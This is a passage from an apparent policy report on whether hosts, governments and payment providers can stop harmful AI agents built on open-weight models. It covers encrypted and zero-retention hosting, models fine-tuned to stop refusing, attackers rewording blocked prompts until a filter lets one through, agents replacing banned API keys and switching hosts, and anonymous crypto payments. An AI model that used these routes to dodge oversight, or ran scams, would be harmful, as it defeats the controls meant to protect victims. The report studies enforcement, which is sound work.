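Many records remain outside the enclave. Venice AI's *Privacy* lists records the company may process for billing, abuse prevention and other purposes. They include account or wallet identifiers, API key identifiers, network addresses, the time and model of each request, token counts and amounts billed. Phala presumably needs at least a key and a token count to charge for its service. Either company could use such records to revoke a key or slow down an account, and Phala could switch off a whole model.

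Providers that cannot read their customers' prompts lose a reason to act against misuse. If an outsider told Phala that an account was running a scam, Phala could close the account but could not confirm the accusation. It could put screening software inside the enclave that would read the decrypted prompts and send out only a warning. That would change the code's fingerprint, so customers who checked it would notice, and some would leave.

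Phala may also be able to use a blockchain registry to decide which enclaves receive their keys, according to an unconfirmed reading relayed in jc-aiwiki, a collection of personal notes. If so, whoever controls the registry could disable an enclave for all of its customers, but could not cut off just one of them.

Agents don't get the full benefit of this encryption. Venice's fully encrypted mode turns off web search, memory and some uses of tools because they need readable text outside the enclave, though an agent's own program can still fetch web pages. Venice requires encryption only for the operator's instructions and the user's messages, so an agent's earlier replies and tool results may pass through Venice in readable form. An operator who reaches Phala through OpenRouter has even less protection, because the router handles every prompt as plain text.

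### Venice's promises, limits and traffic

Venice sells both a chat app and an API. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Venice claimed more than 3.5 million registered users, 1.3 trillion tokens a month and a first profitable quarter. Venice's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, considers surveillance of people's thoughts the industry's defining risk.

A Venice help article promises more privacy than the technical documentation supports. Jack, in *Who can access my data and chat conversations?*, writes that "no one at Venice and no third party can access your chats", since Venice keeps no copy on its servers. But the company offers four modes, and in most of them someone else handles readable text:

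| Mode | Who handles the readable prompt | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice and the model's provider | Venice withholds the customer's identity from the provider |
| Private | Venice and the operator of the graphics processor | A contract that forbids storage |
| TEE | Venice, then the enclave | Hardware, once the prompt has passed through Venice |
| End-to-end encrypted | The enclave only | Encryption on the customer's own machine |

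NEAR AI, which sells the encrypted alternative, says that the graphics processor in Venice's standard setup handles each conversation in plain text, though without the user's identity or history.

Venice's Anonymous mode also makes it harder for developers of closed models to cut off individual users. Venice resells access to these models and passes on prompts without identifying the customer. A developer that recognised a scam could ask Venice to act, or could stop serving Venice, but could not ban the scammer itself.

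Venice AI can ban customers because it issues their API keys and records their use. But a banned customer may soon return. Venice documents a way for autonomous agents to create their own keys, so an agent might be able to replace a closed account without a person's help.

Venice is small next to the leading hosts. It serves 1.3 trillion tokens a month, roughly what DeepInfra served through OpenRouter in half a day in November. But Venice has been growing quickly. OpenRouter recorded 189 billion tokens for it over a month in the spring, and Vantage recorded 54 billion on 26 August alone. A month of OpenRouter traffic at that rate would exceed what Venice reported for its whole business in July, so either demand had risen sharply or 26 August was unusually busy. Phala served 69.6 billion tokens the same day, about as many as in an entire month that spring. Together, Venice and Phala had 0.7%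 of OpenRouter's traffic.

### Models altered so that they do not refuse

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but people who download the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it rarely refuses. Ansari concludes that such fine-tuning removes a model's internal controls, while controls that a platform applies from outside can persist. A host that sells an altered model can therefore still screen prompts and close accounts, but it may not want to, since customers chose the model because it rarely refuses.

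According to SiliconANGLE, Venice removes many of the content filters found in competing tools. Agent operators can easily find models with fewer filters. HanzoBot's *Venice AI*, the setup guide for one agent program, recommends Venice for its lack of logging and for "uncensored models when you need them".

Removing refusals probably helps some harmful agents much more than others. A romance scammer's message looks like any other affectionate message, so an ordinary model would often write it. An agent that fetches the same web page ten thousand times never asks for anything a model would refuse. Refusals are more of an obstacle to computer break-ins, where the prompts contain real attack commands, though the agent can retry or switch to another model.

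A person who uses an altered model may also depend on a single provider. Many open-weight models have only one host, and modified versions with few users are likely to be among them. A scammer who loses an account at the only host of an altered model has to return to the standard version, with its refusals, or run the altered one on rented hardware.

### Why law-abiding customers want these services

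Companies that handle other people's confidential information often have to use services that keep no logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* draws on talks with more than a hundred companies, many of which work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A law firm that let a host's staff review its prompts could breach its duty to its clients, even if the staff were looking only for hackers.

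In the United States, a hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that processes patient records on its behalf. Anthropic's agreement covers its programming tool only if the customer has zero data retention or a special configuration for health data.

It is reasonable to fear that stored prompts will reach someone else. Thieves may target logs, and companies may have to keep them for a lawsuit. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a court in the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

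Some content rules have little to do with preventing harm. Under its *Terms of Service and Content Review*, XAI Router prohibits generating political content as well as pornography and violence, freezes the accounts of customers who often trigger its review, and promises to cooperate fully with the authorities over suspected leaks of Chinese state secrets. A journalist covering China would have good reason to prefer a host that keeps no logs.

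Security researchers complain more about refusals than logs. They have to analyse malicious code, and a cautious model may refuse to help because it can't always distinguish them from the code's author, as the Hugging Face responders found.

### What a host without logs can do about abuse

Suppose a woman realises that the man she has been writing to for weeks is an AI agent, and reports him. A host that had kept a month of prompts could search them for her name or the name the agent used, and find the account within minutes. It could then look for other victims in the same account. A zero-retention host has only times and token counts to search, which makes tracing the agent much harder.

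If the agent is still running, the host can also search incoming prompts for the fake man's name and close the account when it appears, without having stored anything beforehand. This works because an agent sends its whole record with every request, so its next prompt in that conversation should contain the messages it exchanged with this victim. It fails if the scammer has already abandoned that conversation, or if the prompts go straight into an enclave.

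The same habit makes a single request from an agent more revealing than a single question from a person. OpenAI and Anthropic still consider checks on individual requests insufficient. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic adds that the most sophisticated misuse can span several accounts, so even a long record from one account would show only part of it.

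### Screening without storage, and storage without access

A host can check prompts as they arrive and keep only those that look dangerous. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material, including zero-retention requests, and might keep flagged content for human review. Almost nobody defends this material, and the law already requires companies to report it. Screening for scams would be harder, because the software would have to judge whether an affectionate message was sincere.

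OpenRouter also sells more general filters, which can block, flag or log content that violates a policy, according to its *Changelog* (2026). But these are tools for customers who want to control their own staff or users, and a scammer would leave them off.

Keeping flagged requests for a short time would help with the woman's complaint if the filter had caught her conversation. Since 18 October, Google has reserved the right to keep flagged prompts to models on its Vertex cloud service for up to 90 days. OpenRouter calls such policies "Safety Retention". By default, it still allows hosts with these policies for ordinary accounts that require zero retention, but customers can exclude them with one setting. A careful criminal would exclude them and lose access to some models, though probably not to the popular open-weight ones that other hosts serve without retention.

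Storing only the number of flagged requests per account would reveal less than storing the prompts, and it could still expose some attackers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes attackers who reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter had an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts got past it. A host that counted flags could close the account after ten, while a host that kept no record would treat the 300 attempts as unrelated requests.

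OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across a customer's requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and how serious it is, which they can use to decide whether to act. Customers can choose to share the text if they appeal.

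Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also leave the logs in the customer's cloud account, but send the warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's key or the bank's agent has gone wrong, since the bank wants to know. It would be useless against an operator who intends the harm, because that operator would receive the warning.

Both companies limit the risk by restricting who gets zero retention. OpenAI requires prior approval, and Anthropic checks eligibility. On OpenRouter, a customer with $5 of credits can require zero retention for any request without approval, and the router will look for a host that offers it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs therefore answer the objection mainly for large, identified companies, the customers least likely to run scams. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also noted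 in August that neither company had published an independent audit, and that software that scans for misuse has to process the text somewhere, even if no employee can read it.

Hosts of open-weight models would find it hard to make customers accept logging. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Many businesses declined to use it, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not risk exposing its private questions. Anthropic later restored zero retention for eligible customers until the new safeguards were ready. It made this concession even though no other developer could sell them Claude, while a customer who objects to one open-weight host's logs can get the same Kimi or DeepSeek weights from another host.

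## Hosts in different countries and the laws that bind them

Many hosts ask new customers for little information and keep few records, but a government might still order one to close an account or stop running a model. To enforce the order, the government needs something within its jurisdiction, such as a company that a court can fine or machines that the police can switch off.

### Where the hosts are

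OpenRouter gives most hosts a country label. Its list changes often, and the version from May 2026 had 67 entries.

| Country label | Hosts | Tokens in the preceding month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 55.5 trillion | 57% |
| Singapore | 6 | 23.0 trillion | 24% |
| China | 3 | 12.5 trillion | 13% |
| France, the Netherlands and Sweden | 3 | 0.9 trillion | 1% |
| Israel and Indonesia | 3 | 0.02 trillion | Under 0.1% |
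| No label | 15 | 4.9 trillion | 5% |

These figures include closed models. Without the hosts that mainly sell them (Google's two listings, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), the US share falls to about 31%, and hosts labelled Singapore or China have about 60%.

The Singapore label is misleading because five of the six hosts that carry it, with 96% of the tokens, belong to Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance, which LLM Gateway lists as headquartered in China. LLM Gateway also names each company's contracting entity, which signs the customer's contract and which a court would normally deal with first. Of the nine companies it lists with Chinese headquarters, only DeepSeek has a contracting entity with an obviously mainland name. ByteDance, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai use entities whose names end in "Pte. Ltd.", the usual ending for a private company in Singapore. The contracting entity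 may differ for customers in other countries.

A host's machines can be in a different country from both its headquarters and the company that signs the contract. Alibaba Cloud's headquarters are in China, LLM Gateway's contract is with Alibaba Cloud US LLC, and requests go to Singapore unless the customer chooses Frankfurt, Virginia or Beijing. If a scam agent used this service, a US court could order the American company to stop serving it, Singaporean authorities could act against the machines, and Chinese officials could instruct the parent company. Any of the three could interrupt the agent, so an agent can be easier to stop when its host is spread across countries.

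### Powers in the United States

The Commerce Department has shown that it can shut down a closed model within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the department at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. These were then Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

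The letter was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce does not have to consult the public before sending one. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether Commerce had the authority, because a person who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service. Commerce later relaxed the order, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

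A host of Kimi that received such a letter would face the same practical problem as Anthropic. If it had asked its customers only for a payment card, it wouldn't know their nationality and might have to switch the model off for all of them. But each letter binds only one company, so the government would need to write to every US host. The government would also have a weaker case in court, because export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and anyone can download Kimi.

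Routers also had to account for such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether their routing logic, fallback settings or secondary platforms still sent requests to the suspended models.

The US Treasury's sanctions are a better tool against a known person. Once the Treasury adds a name to its main sanctions list, American companies generally may not do business with that person, so one announcement binds every US host. But a host that never asked for a customer's name may not realise it is serving someone on the list.

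Courts can act even when nobody knows who is responsible. In February 2010, at Microsoft's request, a federal court in Virginia ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to disable 277 domains that controlled the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The judge granted the order before the botnet's operators could respond. A victim who could show which host an agent was using might seek a similar order against the agent's account.

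The best-known state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would be little help here. Neither lets the state order a model offline, and neither covers a company that only hosts other developers' models, however many customers it has. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. Those developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

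Congress is considering stronger powers. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after catastrophic harm, and defying the order could cost $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The bill covers developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, so few hosts of open-weight models would qualify. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

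### The US debate over Chinese open-weight models

The US government has come closer to restricting Chinese models as a group than to regulating hosts. In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

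Moonshot reopened the argument in July by announcing Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and publishing its weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says the administration was reportedly considering listing Moonshot and issuing an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

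The two proposals would affect hosts differently. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what American companies can send it, but a host in California that already has the weights doesn't need to send it anything. An order on hosting would apply to that host directly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is a good argument against banning downloads, but it applies much less to Together or Fireworks, which have offices, bank accounts and published price lists.

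The government may already have a legal basis for a hosting order. Executive Order 13873 concerns foreign adversaries that exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. Harvard Law Review considers it a poor fit for the Anthropic case because it targets imports, but a Chinese model on an American server is much closer to an import. Commerce used this authority in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and let existing customers receive updates for about 100 more days. The statute behind the executive order exempts "informational materials", and a host would probably argue that these include model weights.

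Congress has so far concentrated on what the government buys. In December 2025, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and extends to "derivative models", which others have adapted from theirs. Zhou expects some companies that sell to the government to drop Chinese models voluntarily. A host that wants federal customers might do the same.

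A ban on hosting Chinese models would be a crude way to stop one agent. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, measured by tokens, were Chinese open-weight models, so the ban would disrupt many harmless customers. A scammer could also switch to an American open-weight model, such as the one the startup Reflection AI released in October.

### Whether the EU treats a host as a provider

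The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, but it places most of its duties on "providers". The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Moonshot is the provider of Kimi. A host that runs an unmodified copy under the Kimi name does not seem to be its provider. The host is not clearly a "distributor" either, because the Act defines that role for AI systems, such as chatbots, and not for models alone.

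A host that sells its own branded assistant built on Kimi is the provider of that system, and a host that modifies the model heavily can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for such modification at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes far less, so a host that sells such a model would probably stay below the threshold.

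Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Moonshot complied, it would stop selling Kimi in Europe, but other hosts would still have their copies. The procedure would probably take weeks or months, because the Commission would normally gather information from the provider first. Police or prosecutors would have to use national criminal law to close a scammer's account quickly.

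### China's domestic powers and draft export controls

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and allow regulators to suspend a service. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover an abandoned agent in Ohio that calls DeepSeek's servers in China.

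Chinese officials may not need a specific rule to make a company act. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi four days after its parent listed in New York. If they privately instructed DeepSeek to drop a foreign customer, it would probably comply the same day. If that customer were running romance scams, a victim in another country would have no comparable way to get the account closed.

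In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and software sold as an online service. If Alibaba trained a model with a restricted technique, a customer in Texas could still use it through an API running on machines in Beijing, but installing the model on Alibaba's machines in Singapore might require a licence. The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad.

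Developers would need no licence for technology that open-source releases have already made public, so foreign hosts could keep serving the versions of Kimi and DeepSeek they have. They might have to wait longer for new versions, because the ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some releases would need approval. In July, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on "national key sensitive data", though few such models are likely to be sold through routers.

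China might also be able to pressure foreign hosts through Moonshot. Sharma notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If Beijing made Moonshot refuse or end those agreements, Moonshot could sue large hosts that kept serving the model, but small hosts would be unaffected.

### Singapore's emergency powers

Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance for AI, but it has strong laws against online crime. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023, officials can direct an online service to restrict an account without going to court first. For scams and malicious cyber activity, they can act on suspicion before anyone has lost money. Parliament wrote the Act with websites, messaging services and social media in mind, so it is unclear whether it covers an API account whose owner never communicates with anyone through the host.

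The Cybersecurity Act of 2018 is broader. The minister can direct any person or organisation to take the measures needed to counter a serious and imminent threat to essential services, national security or public safety. The minister might, for example, order a data centre to disconnect a host. An agent breaking into power stations would clearly justify such a direction, but a single romance scam almost certainly would not.

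### Whether customers or hosts will move to the laxest country

Some critics expect strict rules to drive activity abroad. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that broad US controls could cause "jurisdictional arbitrage", in which companies choose the country with the most convenient law. It also warns that such controls could leave the authorities knowing less about where models go.

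Customers can easily move to a host in another country. A router's fallback can send a request from Virginia to Singapore without the customer noticing. A network round trip between New York and Singapore takes roughly a quarter of a second, which would add about 28 seconds to the average agent conversation of 112 turns. This delay would hardly affect a scam that runs for weeks.

The convenience of reaching foreign hosts through OpenRouter depends on American companies, namely OpenRouter, its owner Stripe, and the card networks Visa and Mastercard. If the US government ordered OpenRouter to stop sending a model's traffic abroad, customers would need a direct account with a foreign host and a way to pay it, but a determined scammer could arrange both in an afternoon.

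A host has much more to move. It needs advanced chips in its new country, and most are American designs. The new US rule on remote access, covered earlier, makes supplying foreign data centres riskier, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that five more countries now require licences. Chinese chips are an alternative. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers could run DeepSeek's latest model on the day it was released in the spring. But Malaysia's experience suggests that using Chinese chips can be politically difficult. In 2025, its government announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under US pressure.

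The two lists of hosts show little movement towards countries with lax laws so far. Most of the hosts are American, and the Chinese developers that sell abroad have mainly set up companies in Singapore, probably because they wanted a contracting party that foreign customers would trust. Singapore has stronger powers over online crime than most countries. LLM Gateway lists one host in Kazakhstan. This evidence is weak because hosts have had few legal orders to escape and both lists include only companies that a router was willing to work with.

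Cryptocurrency exchanges have faced much more pressure to move. Binance started in Shanghai in 2017 and left for Japan when China ordered exchanges to close that September. Japan's regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration, and it announced a move to Malta. In 2020, the Maltese regulator said that Binance had no authorisation there either. Binance kept its customers through these moves and became the world's largest exchange. But in November 2023, it pleaded guilty in the United States to violating sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Prosecutors based their case on Binance continuing to serve Americans after saying it would block them.

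A host that moved to avoid US law could likewise face prosecution years later if it kept its American customers. A large host would also find it harder to move than an exchange like Binance, which could put its software and accounts on rented servers almost anywhere, because the host would need to find thousands of scarce chips. Most hosts also depend on card payments, whereas Binance could take cryptocurrency.

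Customers also had a reason to follow Binance, because a large exchange has more buyers and sellers and therefore better prices, but an agent gains nothing by following its host abroad. If a strict US law forced Fireworks to close an agent's account, the agent's operator could use a host already in Singapore, and no company would have to relocate.

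## Paying for inference with cryptocurrency and machine payment protocols

A bank card links an account to a person, whichever country the host is in. Banks have to identify their customers, so police who know which card paid for an account can ask the bank who owns the card. A seller can also refuse any new account that pays with a banned customer's card. People can get around both checks with a stolen card or, in some countries, a prepaid card bought with cash.

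A program can't easily get its own payment card, because banks open accounts only for people and registered organisations. But it can create a cryptocurrency wallet in under a second without anyone's permission. A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys: a public key that produces an address others can pay, and a secret key that signs payments. An agent can buy inference without giving a name if the provider accepts payment from a wallet.

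### One purchase under x402

The most widely used way for programs to pay each other is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It makes payment part of an ordinary web request and is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers set aside in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. Its backers now include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Almost all the money moves in USDC, a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency (or stablecoin) issued by Circle.

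Suppose an agent wants to buy one round of inference for 2.3 cents, the price worked out earlier. Coinbase and Polygon, a blockchain whose operators also support x402, describe the exchange in much the same way:

1. The operator buys USDC, usually at an exchange, and sends it to the agent's wallet.
2. The agent's program sends its request to the host, without an account or an API key.
3. The host replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency, the blockchain and the address to pay.
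4. The wallet signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address, and the program repeats the request with the signature attached.
5. The host passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks it against the terms.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
7. The host returns the model's reply and a receipt.

The exchange can refuse to sell the operator USDC, but this no longer matters once the wallet is funded. The host can refuse the request, and it sees the prompt, the wallet's address and the network address. The facilitator can refuse to verify or settle the payment. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), it receives the URL of the purchased resource, a description and a stated reason, all in plain text. It doesn't need the prompt. Circle can freeze the wallet.

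The host chooses the facilitator, so an agent that one facilitator refuses has to find a host that uses another. Coinbase calls the facilitator optional, so a host could also settle payments itself. But a few facilitators handle most of the traffic. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that twenty wallets relayed nine in ten payments of this type on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase built, and served 74,942 sellers. A single wallet had funded all twenty in identical instalments, but Bitquery couldn't identify the owner. If the owner refused certain payers, it could cut them off from tens of thousands of sellers at once, much as a router can cut a customer off from all its hosts.

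Inference is hard to sell through x402 because nobody knows how long a reply will be until the model has written it. The host can charge a fixed price per request and lose money on long replies, or ask the buyer to authorise a maximum and then take only what the reply cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nobody uses the second option. It found only 11 addresses on Base that offered it, and those had earned at most $1,041 between them.

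### Stripe's and Google's protocols

Stripe wrote the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) with Tempo Labs, the company behind a payments blockchain, according to Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)*. MPP also uses the 402 reply, but the buyer can pay by card as well as in stablecoins. To pay by card, the agent presents a shared payment token, which stands for the card without revealing its number. To pay in stablecoins, the agent sends them to a deposit address that Stripe creates for the seller.

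MPP supports both per-request charges and sessions. Dune, a blockchain data company, explains in its documentation that in a session, the buyer locks money in escrow on the blockchain, the seller meters use without recording each request there, and they settle at the end. Sessions suit inference better than a fixed price does. For the $11.50 task priced earlier, an agent could lock up $12 and get 50 cents back.

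Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly a way to prove that a person authorised a purchase. In the design Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate", a digital statement that the seller and the payment company can check. The user signs for the exact basket of goods if present, or otherwise signs instructions beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent buys within them. AP2 works with cards and bank transfers, and an extension connects it to x402.

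| | x402 | MPP | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the money before payment | The agent's wallet | The agent's wallet, an escrow, or the card's bank | Whoever holds it under the chosen payment method |
| Whether a person must approve | No | Not each purchase, though someone has to supply the card if there is one | Yes, at the time or in advance |
| Identity that travels with the payment | A wallet address | A wallet address, or a token that Stripe can link to a card | A signed mandate from the user |

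MPP therefore keeps most of the old identity check for card-token payments, because Stripe and the bank can trace the card even if the host can't, but not for stablecoin payments. According to Forrester's *Why Stripe’s Machine Payments Protocol Signals A Turning Point For Micropayments*, MPP differs from thirty years of failed micropayment schemes mainly in requiring no human decision between request and payment.

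Stripe labels these transactions as machine payments by default, according to MPP's integration guide, *Stripe*, but it records only stablecoin charges of one cent or more. A 2.3-cent round would therefore appear in the seller's Stripe account, but a round on a model a third as expensive would not.

### Which hosts and routers accept these payments

The best-known sellers of open-weight inference bill customers through accounts, even when they pay in cryptocurrency. OpenRouter accepts USDC only for buying prepaid credits. At Venice, an agent can create its own API key, but Venice can revoke it.

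OpenRouter already lets customers avoid the card check by signing in with a cryptocurrency wallet and paying in USDC, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous has little need for x402.

Coinbase runs a catalogue where sellers that take x402 can advertise. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base, but two sellers had generated 77% of them from templates. The listings led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a request for payment. Ling and colleagues don't report how many sold inference.

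Many purchases of inference probably go through intermediaries. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarises a report by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, says that American wallets made 88.1% of x402 payments for inference and connects this to the strength of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Google's Gemini API requires a linked billing account for paid use, so an agent without one would have to buy Gemini's replies from a company that has one. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) also found that when spending on AI services picked up again in mid-2026, it went through a payment router for agents rather than to a single seller.

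An agent can use this kind of intermediary instead of having its own account, but the intermediary still needs an account with its host. If the host closes that account, the agent stops running and all the intermediary's harmless customers lose service too.

Stripe now owns OpenRouter, so it could bring these payments to far more customers. Stripe's *Machine payments* offers both MPP and x402 to businesses selling to agents, but it excludes businesses in New York from stablecoin payments, and OpenRouter is a New York company.

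### How much money moves, and how much of it buys inference

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. FintecDaily's total, which includes other blockchains, is over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average.

Much of this activity is one party paying itself. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They grouped wallets that the same source had funded and looked at whether money ever left each group. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a completely closed loop. Another 64% went between wallets in the same group, and the remaining 15% went outside the group.

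In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Operators had a motive to do this because public rankings list services by number of payments, and it cost them almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire count would cost about $356,000 in fees. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000, although some operators were shutting down their wallets around the same time.

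The study puts genuine spending between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments shown to have reached a named service from an apparently unrelated payer, and it leaves out sellers that don't appear in Coinbase's catalogue. The upper figure includes all spending that the study could not prove to be fictitious.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which Visa paid for, counts $15.0 million in x402 payments up to 21 April 2026, excluding payments it identified as tests or self-dealing. That total falls inside the range. MPP had settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

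Hodge, who writes for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, used different filters on $52.7 million of payments across three blockchains. After he removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million was left. Some of that was speculation, such as people minting joke cryptocurrencies in late 2025. By his tests, 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million came from agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months.

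These tests may miss agents that buy inference. Hodge counts a payer as an agent only if the amounts it pays vary, assuming that a script repeats one purchase while an agent tries different products. An agent that bought every reply from one host at a fixed price would look like a script.

Bitquery's total for August alone is far higher, at $2.59 billion, because it includes everything that uses the same kind of signed transfer. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of it. Agents on Base and Polygon accounted for a tiny amount, which Bitquery puts at about $57,000. Even that estimate seems too low, since Bitquery's own figures show that a loop of one-cent transfers on Polygon comes to that much by itself, and one very busy wallet on Base would add around $55,000.

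Inference was the largest category of purchase in Chainalysis's breakdown, according to FintecDaily, which gives no percentage for it. Hodge's category of AI and agent services combines inference with other products. A share based on the raw number of payments could also mislead. Ling and colleagues traced 8.9 million payments to an operator called ainalyst, and only 1,139 of them went to anyone outside its own group of wallets.

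Even if all of the $25.6 million that Hodge classed as likely commerce had been spent on inference, it would have bought about 23 trillion tokens at $1.10 per million, the average price in the earlier example. OpenRouter handled more than that on 27 November alone, so very few of the agents running on open-weight models can be paying this way yet.

### Freezing an agent's money

Circle can block a wallet from sending or receiving USDC. The USDC contract, the blockchain program that records who owns the coins, keeps a list of blocked addresses and rejects any transfer to or from them, including the signed transfers that x402 uses. An agent with a blocked wallet could still sign a payment, but the facilitator could not settle it, and the host would not send the reply.

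Circle can freeze USDC within hours. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and published the service's addresses. Circle froze about 75,000 USDC at those addresses the same day. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Someone whose wallet Circle froze by mistake might also wait a long time for a remedy.

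Stablecoin issuers sometimes freeze coins without a government order. On 10 August 2021, a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, and Tether froze about $33 million of its stablecoin the same day. The thief began returning the rest the next day and had returned nearly all of it within about two weeks. Under the GENIUS Act, a US law that takes effect by 18 January 2027, issuers must be technically able to carry out lawful orders to freeze their coins.

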